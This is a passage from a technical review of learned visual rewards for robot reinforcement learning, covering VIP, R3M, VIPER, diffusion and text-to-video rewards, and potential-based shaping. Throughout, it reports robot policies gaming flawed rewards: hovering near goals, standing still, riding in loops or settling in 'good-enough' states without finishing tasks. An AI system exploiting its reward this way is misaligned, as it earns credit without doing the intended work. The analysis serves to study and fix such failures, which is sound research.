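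Tian and colleagues tested the explanation by changing the training data. They searched their robot recordings for pairs of images in which the arm had nearly the same joint angles but the objects were probably in different places, and trained the network to treat these as far apart. The network can't get such pairs right from the arm's position alone. The change consistently improved success at pushing objects in simulation, especially when the arm had to push an object and then withdraw. This is good evidence that the network had been relying too much on the arm's position. The method needs joint angles, though, which ordinary human video does not record.

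### VIP and the value function without actions

Ma, Sodhani and colleagues (2022) tried to improve the distance measure itself in *Towards Universal Visual Reward and Representation via Value-Implicit Pre-Training*. Their method, VIP, also estimates time to the goal, but does so by treating human video as a reinforcement learning problem.

The value function in VIP rests on the same penalty as the argument for TimeRewarder, one point lost at every step until the task is done. If the goal image $g$ is $K$ steps away from image $o$, the value of $o$ is

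$$V(o;g) = -(1+\gamma+\gamma^2+\dots+\gamma^{K-1}),$$

where $\gamma$ is 0.98 in VIP's training, so distant steps count slightly less.

Reinforcement learning usually needs a record of actions, which human video lacks. VIP starts with the problem of finding the human policy that collects the most reward while staying close to what the people in the videos did, which seems to require recorded actions. Ma and colleagues use Fenchel duality, a result from convex optimization, to turn this into an equivalent problem over value functions. They assume that each action has only one possible outcome, so the next frame can stand in for the action that produced it, and the actions drop out of the formula.

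The last step is to avoid training a separate value network. VIP simply sets the value to the negative of a distance between embeddings. If $\phi$ is the embedding, write

$$D(o)=\|\phi(o)-\phi(g)\|, \qquad V(o;g)=-D(o).$$

Training takes a stretch of video and uses its last frame as the goal $g$. It also uses the first frame, $o_1$, and pairs of neighbouring frames, $o$ and $o'$, from the middle. The loss is

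$$\mathcal{L} = (1-\gamma)\,\mathbb{E}\big[D(o_1)\big] + \log \mathbb{E}\Big[e^{\,1+\gamma D(o')-D(o)}\Big].$$

Here $\mathbb{E}$ means the average over the training samples. (The equation printed in the paper has the signs of $D(o)$ and $D(o')$ reversed. The version here follows from the derivation and agrees with the paper's pseudocode.)

The first term pulls the first frame towards the last, because Ma and colleagues want the embedding to record that the two frames belong to the same goal-directed activity, even when they look very different. A time-contrastive network would push them apart, since they are the furthest apart in time.

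The term for the middle frames keeps the distances to the goal from all shrinking to zero. Its exponent is zero when $D(o)=1+\gamma D(o')$, which means each frame is about one unit further from the goal than the frame after it. With $\gamma=0.98$, the distances counting back from the goal would be 1, 1.98, 2.94, 3.88 and so on. Training picks random stretches of each video, so any frame may serve as the first, middle or last.

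The exponential penalizes steps in the wrong direction. Suppose the frame two steps from the goal has a distance of 3.5 instead of 1.98. The pair leading into it has an exponent of $1+0.98\times3.5-2.94=1.49$, which contributes about 4.4 to the average instead of 1. The pair leading out of it contributes only 0.2, but the average over the two still rises from 1 to 2.3, so the network can lower the loss by removing this increase in distance.

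Bumps matter because VIP rewards the robot for reducing the distance from one step to the next. If the distance rises somewhere along the correct route, a correct movement gets a negative reward. The state just before the bump is a false peak, where the robot scores better than at any nearby state although the task is unfinished. A planner may stop there if it doesn't plan far enough ahead to get past the bump, and the one in Ma and colleagues' experiments planned only 12 steps ahead. A smooth embedding has fewer of these false peaks.

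### R3M and the evidence for smoothness

The main comparison for VIP is R3M, an embedding built for robot vision (Nair, Rajeswaran and colleagues, 2022). Both methods learned from Ego4D, which contains thousands of hours of first-person video of people cooking, cleaning, gardening and so on. R3M's training adds two terms to a time-contrastive loss. The first, a language loss, trains a second network to score how far a clip has progressed towards fulfilling its written description. The second penalizes large values in the embedding to keep it compact.

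Nair and colleagues tested R3M only as a way to process camera images for robots that learned by copying demonstrations. In a student's apartment, a real robot arm given 20 demonstrations per task succeeded in 56 percent of attempts across five household tasks with R3M, compared with 24 percent with CLIP, a network that matches images to captions. They left the use of R3M as a reward for future work, so its weaknesses in that role don't contradict their claims.

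Ma and colleagues ran the VIP, R3M and CLIP embeddings over demonstrations by a real robot and counted how often the distance to the goal went up from one frame to the next. It went up at 24 percent of steps with VIP, 32 percent with R3M and 44 percent with CLIP. VIP is the smoothest of the three, but with it about a quarter of the steps in a successful demonstration still look like steps backwards.

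In a simulated kitchen with 12 tasks, VIP was also the better reward for planning and reinforcement learning, and its lead over R3M grew when the planner searched more. On eight of the tasks, VIP's reward from at least one camera angle closely followed a carefully hand-written reward. Both embeddings had false peaks in their rewards, but R3M's were much worse. Better visual features probably don't explain VIP's lead, because robots that only copied demonstrations did about equally well with either network (54 percent success with VIP and 56 percent with R3M).

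Ma and colleagues also trained an embedding on a squared error between neighbouring frames, without the term that links the first frame to the last. It worked fairly well when the gripper started near the object and much less well when it started far away. Smoothness over a few frames is apparently not enough when the gripper has far to travel. HOLD-C also has no term linking the first and last frames, but it still beat R3M on pushing and drawer opening after training on about 200 hours of video, compared with 3,500 for R3M. Neither group compared HOLD with VIP, so it is unclear which is better.

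### What smoothness cannot fix

The distance $0.9a+0.1p$ is smooth, and it falls at every step of a demonstration in which the arm and puck move steadily into place. But it gives the arm nine tenths of the weight. Smoothness makes a score easier to optimize, which helps only if the highest score corresponds to the intended outcome.

VIP's theory has the same gap. Ma and colleagues prove that the distance falls at every step of an optimal path if the embedding represents the value function exactly, but the proof doesn't cover a robot that misses the handle. The counts of bumps don't cover this case either, because they come from people and robots doing tasks normally.

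Verghese and Atkeson (2026), in *Human Preference Modeling Using Visual Motion Prediction Improves Robot Skill Learning*, ran into this on a real robot arm. The robot started with a policy learned from ten remote-controlled demonstrations per task, then practised for 100 attempts, which took 60 to 90 minutes, with VIP as its reward. They compared VIP with their own reward, which uses a network trained on first-person videos of people doing the task to predict how points on the relevant objects will move next. The robot earns reward when the points move in the predicted direction.

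| Task | Initial policy | After training on VIP | After training on object motion |
|---|---|---|---|
| Open a microwave | 45% | 23% | 77% |
| Fold a cloth | 45% | 8% | 73% |
| Wipe a counter | 40% | 22% | 57% |

Practice on VIP's reward made the robot worse at all three tasks. In one cloth-folding run, the arm stopped picking up the corner of the cloth. It went directly to the opposite corner, where the goal image showed the gripper, and stayed there. The same failure occurred in the simulated pushing task, although VIP's embedding is smoother and was trained on far more human video than the one used there. In a failed attempt to open the microwave, the gripper missed the handle and pulled back anyway. VIP still gave some reward for the motion, while the object-motion reward gave none because the door had not moved.

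The cloth run is a clear case of exploitation. The other declines are harder to interpret because each task had only three runs, results for the microwave varied widely, and 100 attempts is very little practice. In simulation, where the robot had about twenty times as many steps, VIP did as well as a hand-written reward at opening a cabinet but worse than the object-motion reward on a microwave. The object-motion reward also has the advantage of specializing in a single task, while VIP accepts any goal image.

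VIP had done much better on a real robot when Ma and colleagues used it more cautiously. They collected about 20 demonstrations per task and trained the robot to copy them, giving extra weight to the moments that VIP scored highly. The robot folded a towel in nine out of ten attempts, compared with two when it was trained without the weighting. The tasks and equipment differed, so the comparison doesn't establish why VIP did better here. But a robot that learns only from recorded demonstrations doesn't search for high-scoring behaviour outside them, so it has much less opportunity to find a false positive.

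A goal image can't show whether someone has stirred a pot of soup, and Ma and colleagues acknowledge that many tasks depend on intermediate steps that a single image leaves out. VIP's distance between two images, like HOLD-C's, is also the same in either direction. Pauses distort this score, as they do any score based on time. Verghese and Atkeson point out that every frame before a pause seems further from the goal than it should.

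### Newer rewards from goal images

Recent work mostly keeps the goal image and changes what is used alongside it. *GORDON* (2026) compares scene graphs, which represent the objects in a scene and how they relate, rather than images. It builds the graphs from videos without action labels and rewards the robot for approaching the graphs of demonstrated goal states.

*PROGRESSOR* (Ayalew, Zhang and colleagues, 2024) uses the first image as well as the current one and the goal to predict the fraction of the way covered. In a clip from frame 10 to frame 50, frame 30 should score 0.5. The network also estimates its own uncertainty, and the reward falls when uncertainty is high. After training on first-person videos of people in kitchens, it helped a real robot learn from recorded demonstrations even when half of them were failures. For trial and error in simulation, Ayalew and colleagues instead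 trained the network on expert demonstrations of the simulated tasks, and kept lowering the scores of the robot's own attempts as the robot learned. *ProgAgent* (2026) learns to predict the same fraction from unlabelled expert videos.

*ViVa* (Dashora, Ghosh and Levine, 2025) gives the clearest measurement of how well human video works by itself. They trained a value function on human video from Ego4D, with the current image and the goal image as separate inputs, so the distance from one image to another can differ from the distance back. They then continued training on footage of the simulated robot before adding the value to a true success reward. On a task of picking up an object and placing it in a tray, the value function performed poorly when trained only on human video. With a small amount of robot footage, starting from human video roughly doubled performance, and the benefit shrank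 as robot footage increased.

For two kitchen cabinets, Dashora and colleagues used robot footage of about 1,000 failed attempts, which cover some of the states that human demonstrations miss. They still warn that errors in the value function can lead the robot into states that the function wrongly rates as close to the goal. They suggest continuing to train the value function while the robot practises, so that the robot's visits to those states provide the missing counterexamples.

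## Rewards from the likelihood of a video model

Video likelihood scores the movement throughout a task, whereas a goal image shows only the end. The robot receives a higher reward when its camera records a frame to which a model trained on videos of the task assigned a high probability. Nobody has to choose a goal image or make the robot follow a fixed schedule. The main weakness is that a motionless scene is often the easiest to predict, so the robot can receive a high reward for staying still.

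### How VIPER scores a frame

*Video Prediction Models as Rewards for Reinforcement Learning* (Escontrela, Adeniji et al., 2023) introduced a method of this kind called VIPER (Video Prediction Rewards). VIPER first compresses each frame, because a 64-by-64-pixel image contains 12,288 colour values and predicting them one at a time would be slow. A network called a VQ-GAN replaces the image with a small grid of codes, each an entry in a codebook of 1,024 visual patterns. For simulated robot arms the grid is 16 by 16, so each code covers a patch roughly four pixels wide.

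An autoregressive transformer then learns to predict the codes one after another, much as a language model predicts words. For each code it uses the codes already filled in for the same frame and the codes of earlier frames. If $z_t^i$ is code $i$ of frame $t$ and each frame has $Z$ codes, the log-probability of the next frame $x_{t+1}$ is

$$\ln p(x_{t+1}\mid x_{1:t}) \approx \sum_{i=1}^{Z}\ln p\big(z_{t+1}^i\mid z_{t+1}^{1:i-1},\,z_{1:t}\big).$$

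This number is an approximation because computing the exact probability of an image would require summing over every possible grid of codes. The agent receives the number as its reward for the step. The transformer stays fixed once it has learned from the videos.

Suppose a frame from the puck robot has 256 codes. The model gives probability 0.99 to 250 of them and 0.5 to the six along the edge of the moving arm. The reward is 250 × ln 0.99 + 6 × ln 0.5, or about −6.7. Now suppose the puck stays still when the model predicted it would slide, so one of the 250 codes has probability 0.001 instead. The reward drops by another 6.9. A single patch can therefore affect the reward more than the rest of the frame does, which is an advantage over a goal-image distance that depends mostly on the arm.

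The penalty may not last, though, because VIPER's model uses at most 16 earlier frames. Once the miss is further back than that, the input shows only an arm moving and a puck lying still, and the model may predict both quite well.

### The most likely video is not a typical one

An agent that maximizes this reward seeks the most probable video. Escontrela and colleagues use a coin to explain why that is the wrong aim. If the coin lands heads with probability 0.6, a run of 1,000 tosses will contain about 600 heads. But the most probable single sequence is 1,000 heads, which will almost certainly never occur.

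Each head adds ln 0.6, or −0.51, to the log-likelihood of a sequence, and each tail adds ln 0.4, or −0.92. A thousand heads total −511, while any particular sequence with 600 heads totals −673 and is about $10^{70}$ times less probable. But more than $10^{290}$ sequences have exactly 600 heads and only one has no tails, so random tosses are far more likely to give 600 heads than 1,000. An agent that is rewarded for likelihood and can choose the outcome of every toss will choose heads each time, because the number of similar sequences doesn't affect its reward.

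The same thing happens with images. A model trained on handwritten digits often gives its highest probability to a plain background with no digit, although the training set contains no such picture.

Standing still can be a robot's equivalent of all heads. Suppose the demonstrators move an arm so slowly that it advances one notch in every fourth frame and looks unchanged in the other three. A robot that stays still earns a log-likelihood of ln 0.75, or −0.29, at every step. A robot that moves exactly as the demonstrators do averages −0.56 per step, so the motionless robot scores higher for as long as the attempt lasts.

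### Matching the videos instead

To correct this, Escontrela and colleagues changed the aim from finding the most probable video to producing the same range of videos as the model. Let $q$ be the probability distribution over the videos that the agent's behaviour produces and $p$ the model's distribution. A standard measure of the gap between them is the Kullback–Leibler divergence,

$$\mathrm{KL}(q\,\|\,p)=\mathbb{E}_q\big[\ln q(x_{1:T})-\ln p(x_{1:T})\big],$$

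which is zero only when the two distributions are identical. The log-probability of a whole video is the sum of the log-probabilities of its frames, each given the frames before it. Splitting both terms in this way, and leaving out the first frame because the agent doesn't control it, gives

$$-\mathrm{KL}(q\,\|\,p)=\sum_t \mathbb{E}_q\Big[\ln p(x_{t+1}\mid x_{1:t})+H\big(q(\cdot\mid x_{1:t})\big)\Big].$$

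The first term is the VIPER reward. The second, $H$, is the entropy of the agent's next frame, which measures how varied its behaviour is. To match the videos, an agent must therefore earn a high likelihood and keep its behaviour varied.

In the coin example, always choosing heads gives a reward of −0.51 per toss and no entropy, so the total is −0.51. Choosing heads 60 percent of the time lowers the average reward to −0.67 but adds 0.67 of entropy, so the total is zero, the best possible value. Tossing a fair coin is slightly too varied and gives a total of −0.02.

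VIPER doesn't compute this entropy. It substitutes an exploration bonus, $r^{\text{expl}}$, and the agent maximizes

$$r_t=\ln p(x_{t+1}\mid x_{1:t})+\beta\,r_t^{\text{expl}} .$$

In some experiments the bonus was high where several networks made different predictions about what would happen next. In others it was high where a network failed to reproduce the output of a fixed random network, as it tends to do on unfamiliar images. Both bonuses reward novelty, which is related to entropy but not the same, so the derivation justifies adding such a term but doesn't guarantee that the agent will match the videos. *Imitation by Predicting Observations* (2021), an earlier likelihood method, follows the derivation more closely. It trains one model on the demonstrator's frames and another on the imitator's, so that the reward can include an estimate of $q$ as well as $p$.

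Escontrela and colleagues tested different values of $\beta$, the weight of the bonus, on simulated bodies from the DeepMind Control Suite, a standard set of movement problems. Behaviour collapsed when they set $\beta$ to zero. Performance rose as they increased it, and an equal weighting worked well. Removing the bonus doesn't always cause a collapse, however. Yang, Zu and colleagues (2026) built on VIPER in *Reinforcement Learning from Cross-domain Videos with Video Prediction Model*. When they removed the bonus on three tasks from the same suite, some results improved, while others, such as those for a running cheetah, became much worse.

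### What VIPER achieved

VIPER's training videos showed trained agents, which had learned from the true reward, and simulated robot arms controlled by a motion planner that knew the exact state of the scene. None of the videos showed people. Escontrela and colleagues tested the method on 28 tasks, all in simulation or games. The agents trained with VIPER saw only images and received no task reward, and the researchers judged them by the true reward.

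| Tasks | Source of the videos | Compared with an agent trained on the true reward |
|---|---|---|
| 15 movement tasks with simulated bodies | Best 50 of 1,000 runs by a trained agent, per task | Slightly worse |
| 7 Atari games | Best 100 of 1,000 runs by a trained agent, per game | Close behind |
| 6 tasks with a simulated robot arm | 100 runs by a motion planner, per task | Better |

The movement results are impressive because the agent in the comparison had a detailed reward and direct access to the simulator's state. The comparison was easier to win on the arm tasks, where the true reward gives little guidance until the agent completes a long sequence of correct actions. VIPER also beat an adversarial method in all three groups. In that method, a network learns to tell the agent's frames from the expert's.

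Another experiment trained the model on videos of two simulated arms, one performing 23 tasks and the other 30, with 20 in common. The resulting reward was then used to train one arm on a task that only the other arm performed in the videos. So the likelihood can generalize to a new combination of arm and task, at least when the videos include each separately.

### Four failures and their repairs

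When the video model for the arm learned from every frame, it gave high likelihood to stationary videos, and the policies rarely moved or touched anything. This is exploitation, because the policies earned a high reward without completing the task. Escontrela and colleagues suspect that neighbouring frames showed very little movement because the arm's control steps were frequent and it started slowly. The arm results depend on their fix, which was to keep only every fourth frame, both for training the model and for computing the reward.

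The slow arm from the earlier example shows why this can help. If the arm's movement in each frame is independent of its movement in the others, then after four frames it has not moved in 32 percent of cases and has moved exactly one notch in 42 percent. Moving one notch in four frames is therefore more likely than standing still, and it matches the demonstrators' average speed.

Agents again often settled into a stationary pose when Escontrela and colleagues replaced the transformer with a deterministic predictor, which outputs a single embedding of the future instead of a probability for each possibility. The reward was minus the prediction error, and the stationary pose scored highly. One likely reason is that a single prediction averages the possible futures. If half the demonstrators move a hand one centimetre to the left and half move it one centimetre to the right, the prediction with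 the smallest squared error is no movement. An agent that stays still then earns a higher reward than one that makes either demonstrated movement. The transformer can give left and right a probability of one half each, and it performed better. Escontrela and colleagues recommend a probabilistic version of the deterministic predictor but did not test one.

The Pong agent's play became erratic when the opponent scored during training. The opponent's score was always zero in the expert videos, so the scoreboard now showed a number that had never appeared there. The agent couldn't undo the point, so every later frame differed from the expert videos however well it played. Masking the scoreboard when training the video model made the policies more stable. To use this fix, someone has to know which part of the picture is irrelevant, which is easy for a scoreboard and harder for shadows or a sleeve.

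Adding the exploration bonus fixes the remaining failure, the collapse that occurs without it. Escontrela and colleagues also warn about problems they did not fix. A coarse grid of codes can lose small objects, such as the ball in the game Breakout, and a reward computed from those codes then can't depend on where the ball is. A puck seen from across a room could disappear in the same way. If the scene or the demonstrator is unpredictable, the agent may also learn to favor states where the model's predictions are least uncertain.

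### Diffusion models and the entropy reward

*Diffusion Reward* (Huang, Jiang and colleagues, 2023) found that VIPER's likelihood fell sharply on expert videos the model had not seen, although the behaviour in them was just as good. It replaced the transformer with a video diffusion model, which generates a frame by starting from random noise and removing it step by step. It also stopped scoring the frame the camera recorded.

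Their reward instead depends on how much the model's own predictions vary. Given the last two frames, which they call the history $c$, the model generates a next frame $z$, and the reward is an estimate of

$$-H\big(p(\cdot\mid c)\big)=\mathbb{E}_{p}\big[\ln p(z\mid c)\big].$$

The possible continuations vary less after an expert's frames than after a random policy's. With the 0.6 coin, the entropy reward is −0.67 whether the toss lands heads or tails, so an agent gains nothing by choosing heads. But the agent could still gain by switching to a coin that lands heads 90 percent of the time, for which the reward is −0.33. The entropy reward therefore favours predictable situations, though no longer the single most likely outcome within them. Huang and colleagues compared expert videos with partly and fully random ones, so their comparison does not show how the reward would treat an arm that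 stops.

The videos came from hand-written scripts and trained agents in simulation. On ten simulated manipulation tasks, the method improved on the best rival by 38 percent for grippers and 35 percent for robot hands. Every method compared also received the true success signal. In nine of the ten tasks, the novelty bonus had a weight of 0.95 and the entropy reward 0.05, after rescaling. Performance dropped when the bonus had almost none of the weight or almost all of it. In the tenth task, turning a pen in the hand, the researchers removed the bonus because exploring led the hand to drop the pen.

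The success signal is important. *TeViR* (Chen, Li and colleagues, 2025) removed it and trained simulated arms for two million steps on eight Meta-World tasks. Both VIPER and the entropy reward failed on most of them. The arm trained on the entropy reward learned to close a door and then lost the ability. This could be exploitation, if the learned reward kept rising as success fell, or it could be unstable training, but the curves show only success, so they can't distinguish the two.

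### Rewards from large text-to-video models

The models described so far learned from videos of the agent's tasks or closely related ones. *Text-Aware Diffusion for Policy Learning* (Luo, He and colleagues, 2024) instead used general-purpose image and video generators without further training. An engineer describes the behaviour in words, such as "a person walking", and the generator scores the agent's frames.

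Their method, TADPoLe, adds random noise to a frame and has the generator predict that noise twice, once with the description and once without. One part of the reward is the difference between the two predictions, which Luo and colleagues expect to be larger when the picture fits the words. The other is the amount by which the description reduces the prediction error:

$$r^{\text{rec}}=\|\hat\epsilon-\epsilon\|^2-\|\hat\epsilon_y-\epsilon\|^2,$$

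where $\epsilon$ is the noise, $\hat\epsilon$ the prediction without the text and $\hat\epsilon_y$ the prediction with it. A low error roughly means that the generator gives the frame a high likelihood. Because the formula subtracts one error from the other, a picture that is easy to predict under any description gains little from being easy.

A simulated humanoid learned to stand almost as well as with the true reward (254 points against 288). Judging walking requires several frames at once, so Luo and colleagues used a video generator for that task. The humanoid scored 146 points, against 275 with the true reward, and a simulated dog scored 60 against 280. But most of the 25 people who watched the dog agreed that it was walking. With another reward, which compared video and text embeddings, the dog struck a pose and held it. Luo and colleagues warn that their own reward could also leave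 an agent motionless if it responds mainly to the noun in the description, because a dog standing still already matches the word "dog". On ten Meta-World tasks, with the true success signal added, the average success rate was 51 percent.

Later methods generate a video of the task and compare the robot with it. Chen and colleagues' method starts from a photograph of the scene and a description, and generates eight images of the task being done. Its generator was trained on 30 scripted videos per task and camera. At each step the robot earns reward for resembling one of the eight images and for how far along the sequence that image is. An image counts only after the robot has come close to the earlier ones, so the robot can't skip ahead. Without the true success signal, this method did much better than VIPER or the entropy reward on the eight tasks. On several of them, though, it never became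 fully reliable, because the arm learned behaviour that only looked like the generated video.

In *Goal-Driven Reward by Video Diffusion Models for Reinforcement Learning*, Wang, Wu and colleagues (2025) also generate a goal video, using a large model they fine-tuned on robot footage, and add the resulting reward to the task's own. They show one attempt per method at moving a puck between bins in simulation. With TADPoLe, the arm never touched the puck. With the entropy reward, it grasped the puck but carried it away from the target. Without the learned scores for these attempts, we can't tell whether the policies were exploiting their rewards or had just learned badly.

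The tendency to favour easy pictures persists in the newest models. Zhang, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *SPAR*, studied rewards for choosing the most physically realistic of several generated videos. A reward based on prediction error preferred a video in which a cup barely changed under a load to one in which it was crushed. Their remedy takes frames from the same video, repeats each to make a frozen clip, and measures the prediction error on those clips as well:

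$$B=E_{\text{frozen}}-E_{\text{video}} .$$

This corrects for scenery that is easy to predict, and with further refinements it chose better videos on three benchmarks. It would not necessarily make a robot move, because a video of a motionless robot is the same as its own frozen clip, so $B$ is zero. A moving robot scores higher only if the model predicts its movement better than it predicts a still picture. Zhang and colleagues did not train robots with it.

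### Where the human footage is missing

Very few experiments have tested a likelihood reward trained on videos of people doing the task, and none of the experiments above is a clear example. The general-purpose generators were no doubt trained on footage of many people, but nobody has measured what that footage contributes to the reward. *From Egocentric Human Video to Robot Manipulation* (2026), a survey, describes the entropy reward as learning from expert videos. The predictive reward it lists for first-person human video compares the motion of objects rather than using likelihood.

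The embodiment gap is an obvious obstacle, because a model that has learned to predict hands may give a low probability to every frame with a gripper in it, whatever the gripper does. Yang and colleagues found that VIPER coped fairly well when they changed the colour of a simulated body, but its performance collapsed when they made the body thicker. They restored much of the performance by adding a network that redraws each of the agent's frames in the style of the expert videos before the video model scores it. On a pole-balancing task, however, slightly worse redrawing made training fail completely. Their experts were also simulated agents. When they applied the reward to recordings of a real arm, it followed the true reward well, but they did not train the arm with it. A similar translation from human footage is possible, since an older system called AVID, which *From Egocentric Human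 Video to Robot Manipulation* also covers, turned videos of people into videos of a robot. AVID used the translated videos to reward the completion of stages, not likelihood.

The object-motion reward of Verghese and Atkeson is the nearest relative trained on human video. If $\Delta\hat p$ is the predicted movement of a point on an object and $\Delta p$ the observed one, the reward is

$$r_t=\sum_{p}\max\!\left(\frac{\Delta\hat p\cdot\Delta p}{\|\Delta\hat p\|\,\|\Delta p\|},\,0\right).$$

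An object that stays still earns no reward, even if stillness is easy to predict, and the gripper's appearance isn't included in the sum. The prediction is a single best guess, without probabilities. Verghese and Atkeson also tried a diffusion model, which predicted the motion more accurately but was so slow that they went back to the simpler model.

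## Turning the score into a reward for each step

A learned score rates how good a moment looks, but an optimizer needs a reward at every step. An engineer can reward the robot with its score at each step, with only the increase in its score, or once at the end. This choice can determine whether the optimizer exploits a flaw in the score.

$\Phi(s)$ is the score of state $s$, and higher scores are better. For a goal image, $\Phi$ is minus the distance. Suppose the puck robot scores 0.3 at the start, 0.9 when its gripper hovers over the mark and 1 when the puck is on the mark. An attempt lasts 100 steps. One policy starts hovering after 10 steps and stays there. Another scores 0.3 for 50 steps while it gets behind the puck and pushes it, then has the puck on the mark for the last 50.

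| Payment | Total for hovering | Total for pushing |
|---|---|---|
| The score, at every step | 84 | 65 |
| The increase in the score, at every step | 0.6 | 0.7 |
| The score, once at the end | 0.9 | 1.0 |

The score ranks success above hovering, but hovering collects more total reward if the engineer uses the score as the reward at every step. Pushing would collect as much only in attempts longer than 290 steps. Rewarding each step's increase in score favours the same policy as rewarding only the final score, because the increases add up to the final score minus the first one. It also gives the robot guidance during the attempt. None of these three rewards would help if hovering scored higher than success.

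### Rewards that cancel around a loop

Rewarding increases in the score only works if the robot also loses reward when the score falls. In the lecture slides *Policy invariance under reward transformations*, Klassen (2016) quotes a 1998 account by Randløv and Alstrøm of an agent learning to ride a bicycle. They rewarded it for driving towards a goal but did not punish it for driving away, and it rode in circles with a radius of 20 to 50 metres around the starting point. In Klassen's simplified version, the agent loses 1 for every step, earns 100 for reaching the goal, and earns an extra 3 for a step in the right direction. A step forward and a step back together earn 2 − 1 = 1, so going back and forth forever earns more than reaching the goal. Subtracting a further 3 for the step back changes that total to −2, so the agent no longer gains by repeating the two steps.

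Verghese and Atkeson's object-motion reward has a similar weakness, because it rewards movement in the predicted direction but does not penalize movement the other way. A robot could in principle accumulate reward by repeatedly opening and closing a microwave.

Discounting complicates the repair, because a later charge counts for less than an earlier payment. Ng, Harada and Russell (1999), in *Policy Invariance Under Reward Transformations*, worked out the correct charge. Their method, potential-based shaping, adds this amount to the task reward at each step:

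$$F(s,s')=\gamma\Phi(s')-\Phi(s).$$

Here $s'$ is the state after the step. Over three steps, the discounted total is

$$(\gamma\Phi_1-\Phi_0)+\gamma(\gamma\Phi_2-\Phi_1)+\gamma^2(\gamma\Phi_3-\Phi_2)=\gamma^3\Phi_3-\Phi_0 .$$

In the discounted sum of rewards, each score between the first and the last appears twice with opposite signs and cancels. Suppose $\gamma=0.99$ and a robot raises its score from 0 to 1, then lowers it to 0 again. The first step gives a reward of 0.99 and the second gives −1, which discounting reduces to −0.99, so the total is zero. For a loop of $k$ steps that starts and ends at a score $\Phi$, the total reward is $(\gamma^k-1)\Phi$, the same as the robot would get by standing still for $k$ steps.

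If the attempt continues forever and the score stays within fixed limits, the final term shrinks to zero and the total is $-\Phi_0$ whatever the robot does. Adding the shaping reward therefore changes the value of every policy from a given starting state by the same amount, so the best policy stays the best. Ng and colleagues also proved that any other change to the original reward, apart from rescaling it, can make a worse policy optimal in some environment.

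The cancellation works even if the score is inaccurate, as long as the same number appears in both places. Wiewiora shows in *Potential-Based Shaping and Q-Value Initialization are Equivalent* that, for several learning algorithms, potential-based shaping produces the same updates as giving the robot different initial estimates of how much each action is worth. A misleading score is therefore like a bad first guess. It may waste a lot of practice, but experience can correct it. Klassen notes that the ideal potential is the highest value the robot can achieve from each state, which HOLD and VIP try to estimate from human video.

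### The plain difference

VIP pays the plain difference, $\Phi(s')-\Phi(s)$, without the factor $\gamma$. With $\gamma=0.99$, raising the score by 1 and lowering it again now earns 1 − 0.99 = 0.01 per loop. Ma and colleagues rewrite the difference as

$$\Phi(s')-\Phi(s)=(1-\gamma)\,\Phi(s')+\big[\gamma\Phi(s')-\Phi(s)\big].$$

The bracket is potential-based shaping, so it does not affect which policy is best. The remaining term is the first reward in the table, the score at every step, divided by 100. Ma and colleagues say that their reward preserves the optimal policy. That policy is the best one for the raw distance, and it isn't guaranteed to accomplish the task.

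Going back and forth between 0 and 1 forever earns about 0.50 in total, while going up once and staying there earns 1. A robot that can hold a high score therefore earns more by staying where it is. Suppose the puck robot is hovering at 0.9. To finish the task, it must back away, which lowers the score to 0.3 at once, and then push the puck onto the mark 40 steps later. The plain difference gives a reward of −0.6 now and 0.7 later, which discounting reduces to 0.47. Finishing therefore earns −0.13 in total, while staying put earns 0. A success reward of 1, worth 0.67 after discounting, would make finishing worthwhile, but one of 0.1 would not.

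*Robo-Dopamine* (Tan, Chen and colleagues, 2025) found signs of this on real robots. The team trained a progress model on about 3,400 hours of video of real robots, simulated robots and people, with human video making up about a quarter of the frames. On three real tasks, robots trained with potential-based shaping succeeded in 85.0 percent of attempts on average. Robots trained without it succeeded in 41.3 percent and settled in "good-enough" states without finishing the task. The effect is large, but it comes from one comparison on three tasks.

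Rewards around a loop can also fail to cancel when they aren't computed from one score per state. TimeRewarder estimates the progress between two images directly. If it estimates +0.10 for a movement and −0.08 for the return, the loop gives a net reward of 0.02 even without discounting. Training on reversed pairs pushes the two estimates towards cancelling but can't guarantee that they will.

### What the guarantee depends on

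Potential-based shaping doesn't change which policies are best under the task reward. If there is no task reward, every policy earns the same total in an endless attempt, so the robot has no reason to prefer one over another. Shaping also preserves any mistake in the task reward. Tan and colleagues, for example, give the robot a reward of 1 when their own model estimates progress of at least 0.95. A near miss that reaches this threshold therefore counts as success, and shaping leaves the robot's incentive to reach it in place.

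Real attempts also end, and if the last state keeps its score, the shaping total after $T$ steps is $\gamma^T\Phi(s_T)-\Phi(s_0)$, which depends on where the robot stops. After 100 steps with $\gamma=0.99$, the hovering robot has earned about 0.03 and a robot that never moved has earned −0.19. The remedy, associated with *Reward Shaping in Episodic Reinforcement Learning* (Grzes, 2017), is to give every final state a potential of zero. The last step then cancels the score the robot has built up, so both totals are −0.3.

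Nie, Fan and colleagues (2026) follow this rule in *Event2Reward*. They pretrained a progress model on about 20,000 hours of robot demonstrations and human video, then trained it further on recordings of robots, including failures. They freeze the model before using it as a potential alongside a success reward. After 30 minutes of practice, real robots succeeded in 60.0 percent of attempts on three insertion tasks, 36.7 percentage points more than with the success reward alone. The experiment shows that the whole method helps, but doesn't isolate the effect of how it turns the score into a reward.

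*AtomicRL* (2026) instead sets the shaping reward to zero on the last step, including when time runs out. Unlike the previous rule, this lets the robot keep the score it has built up, because no final penalty cancels it. The method also reduces the weight of the shaping reward as training proceeds, so this leftover incentive matters less over time.

### When paying at every step works better

Rewarding a robot only for reducing its distance to the goal is safer, but it doesn't always make the robot learn faster. HOLD penalizes the robot at every step for its distance to the goal image. On the simulated pushing task, Alakuijala and colleagues also tried rewarding only the reduction in distance, but the distance penalty clearly worked better for both versions of HOLD. For HOLD-R, they tried dividing the reduction by five different constants, the largest a thousand times the smallest, and it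 did worse with all of them, so a badly chosen scale is an unlikely explanation.

"Learning Reward Functions for Robotic Manipulation by Observing Humans" suggests that rewarding reductions in the estimated distance to the goal may be noisier than penalising the robot at each step by the distance remaining. On human clips held out from training, estimates from the paper's HOLD-R model were off by an average of 18 frames, while the true distance changes by only one frame between neighbouring images. Neighbouring images probably share much of the error, which subtraction removes, but the rest could still hide such a small change. A per-step penalty lets the robot compare states that are far apart, where the true difference is larger.

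Because the penalty applies at every step, its size relative to the success reward matters more. Alakuijala and colleagues divided HOLD-R's distance by a constant, $T$. With $T=45$, the average number of frames in a training clip, the penalty at the start of a push was about one third, compared with a success reward of 1. With $T=10$, the penalty was about 1.5, and the arm improved fastest at first, but its performance dropped for a while later in training. They thought the policy was fitting the distance at the expense of the success reward. $T=45$ gave the best balance of speed and stability. For the drawer task, where attempts were twice as long, $T=100$ worked much better.

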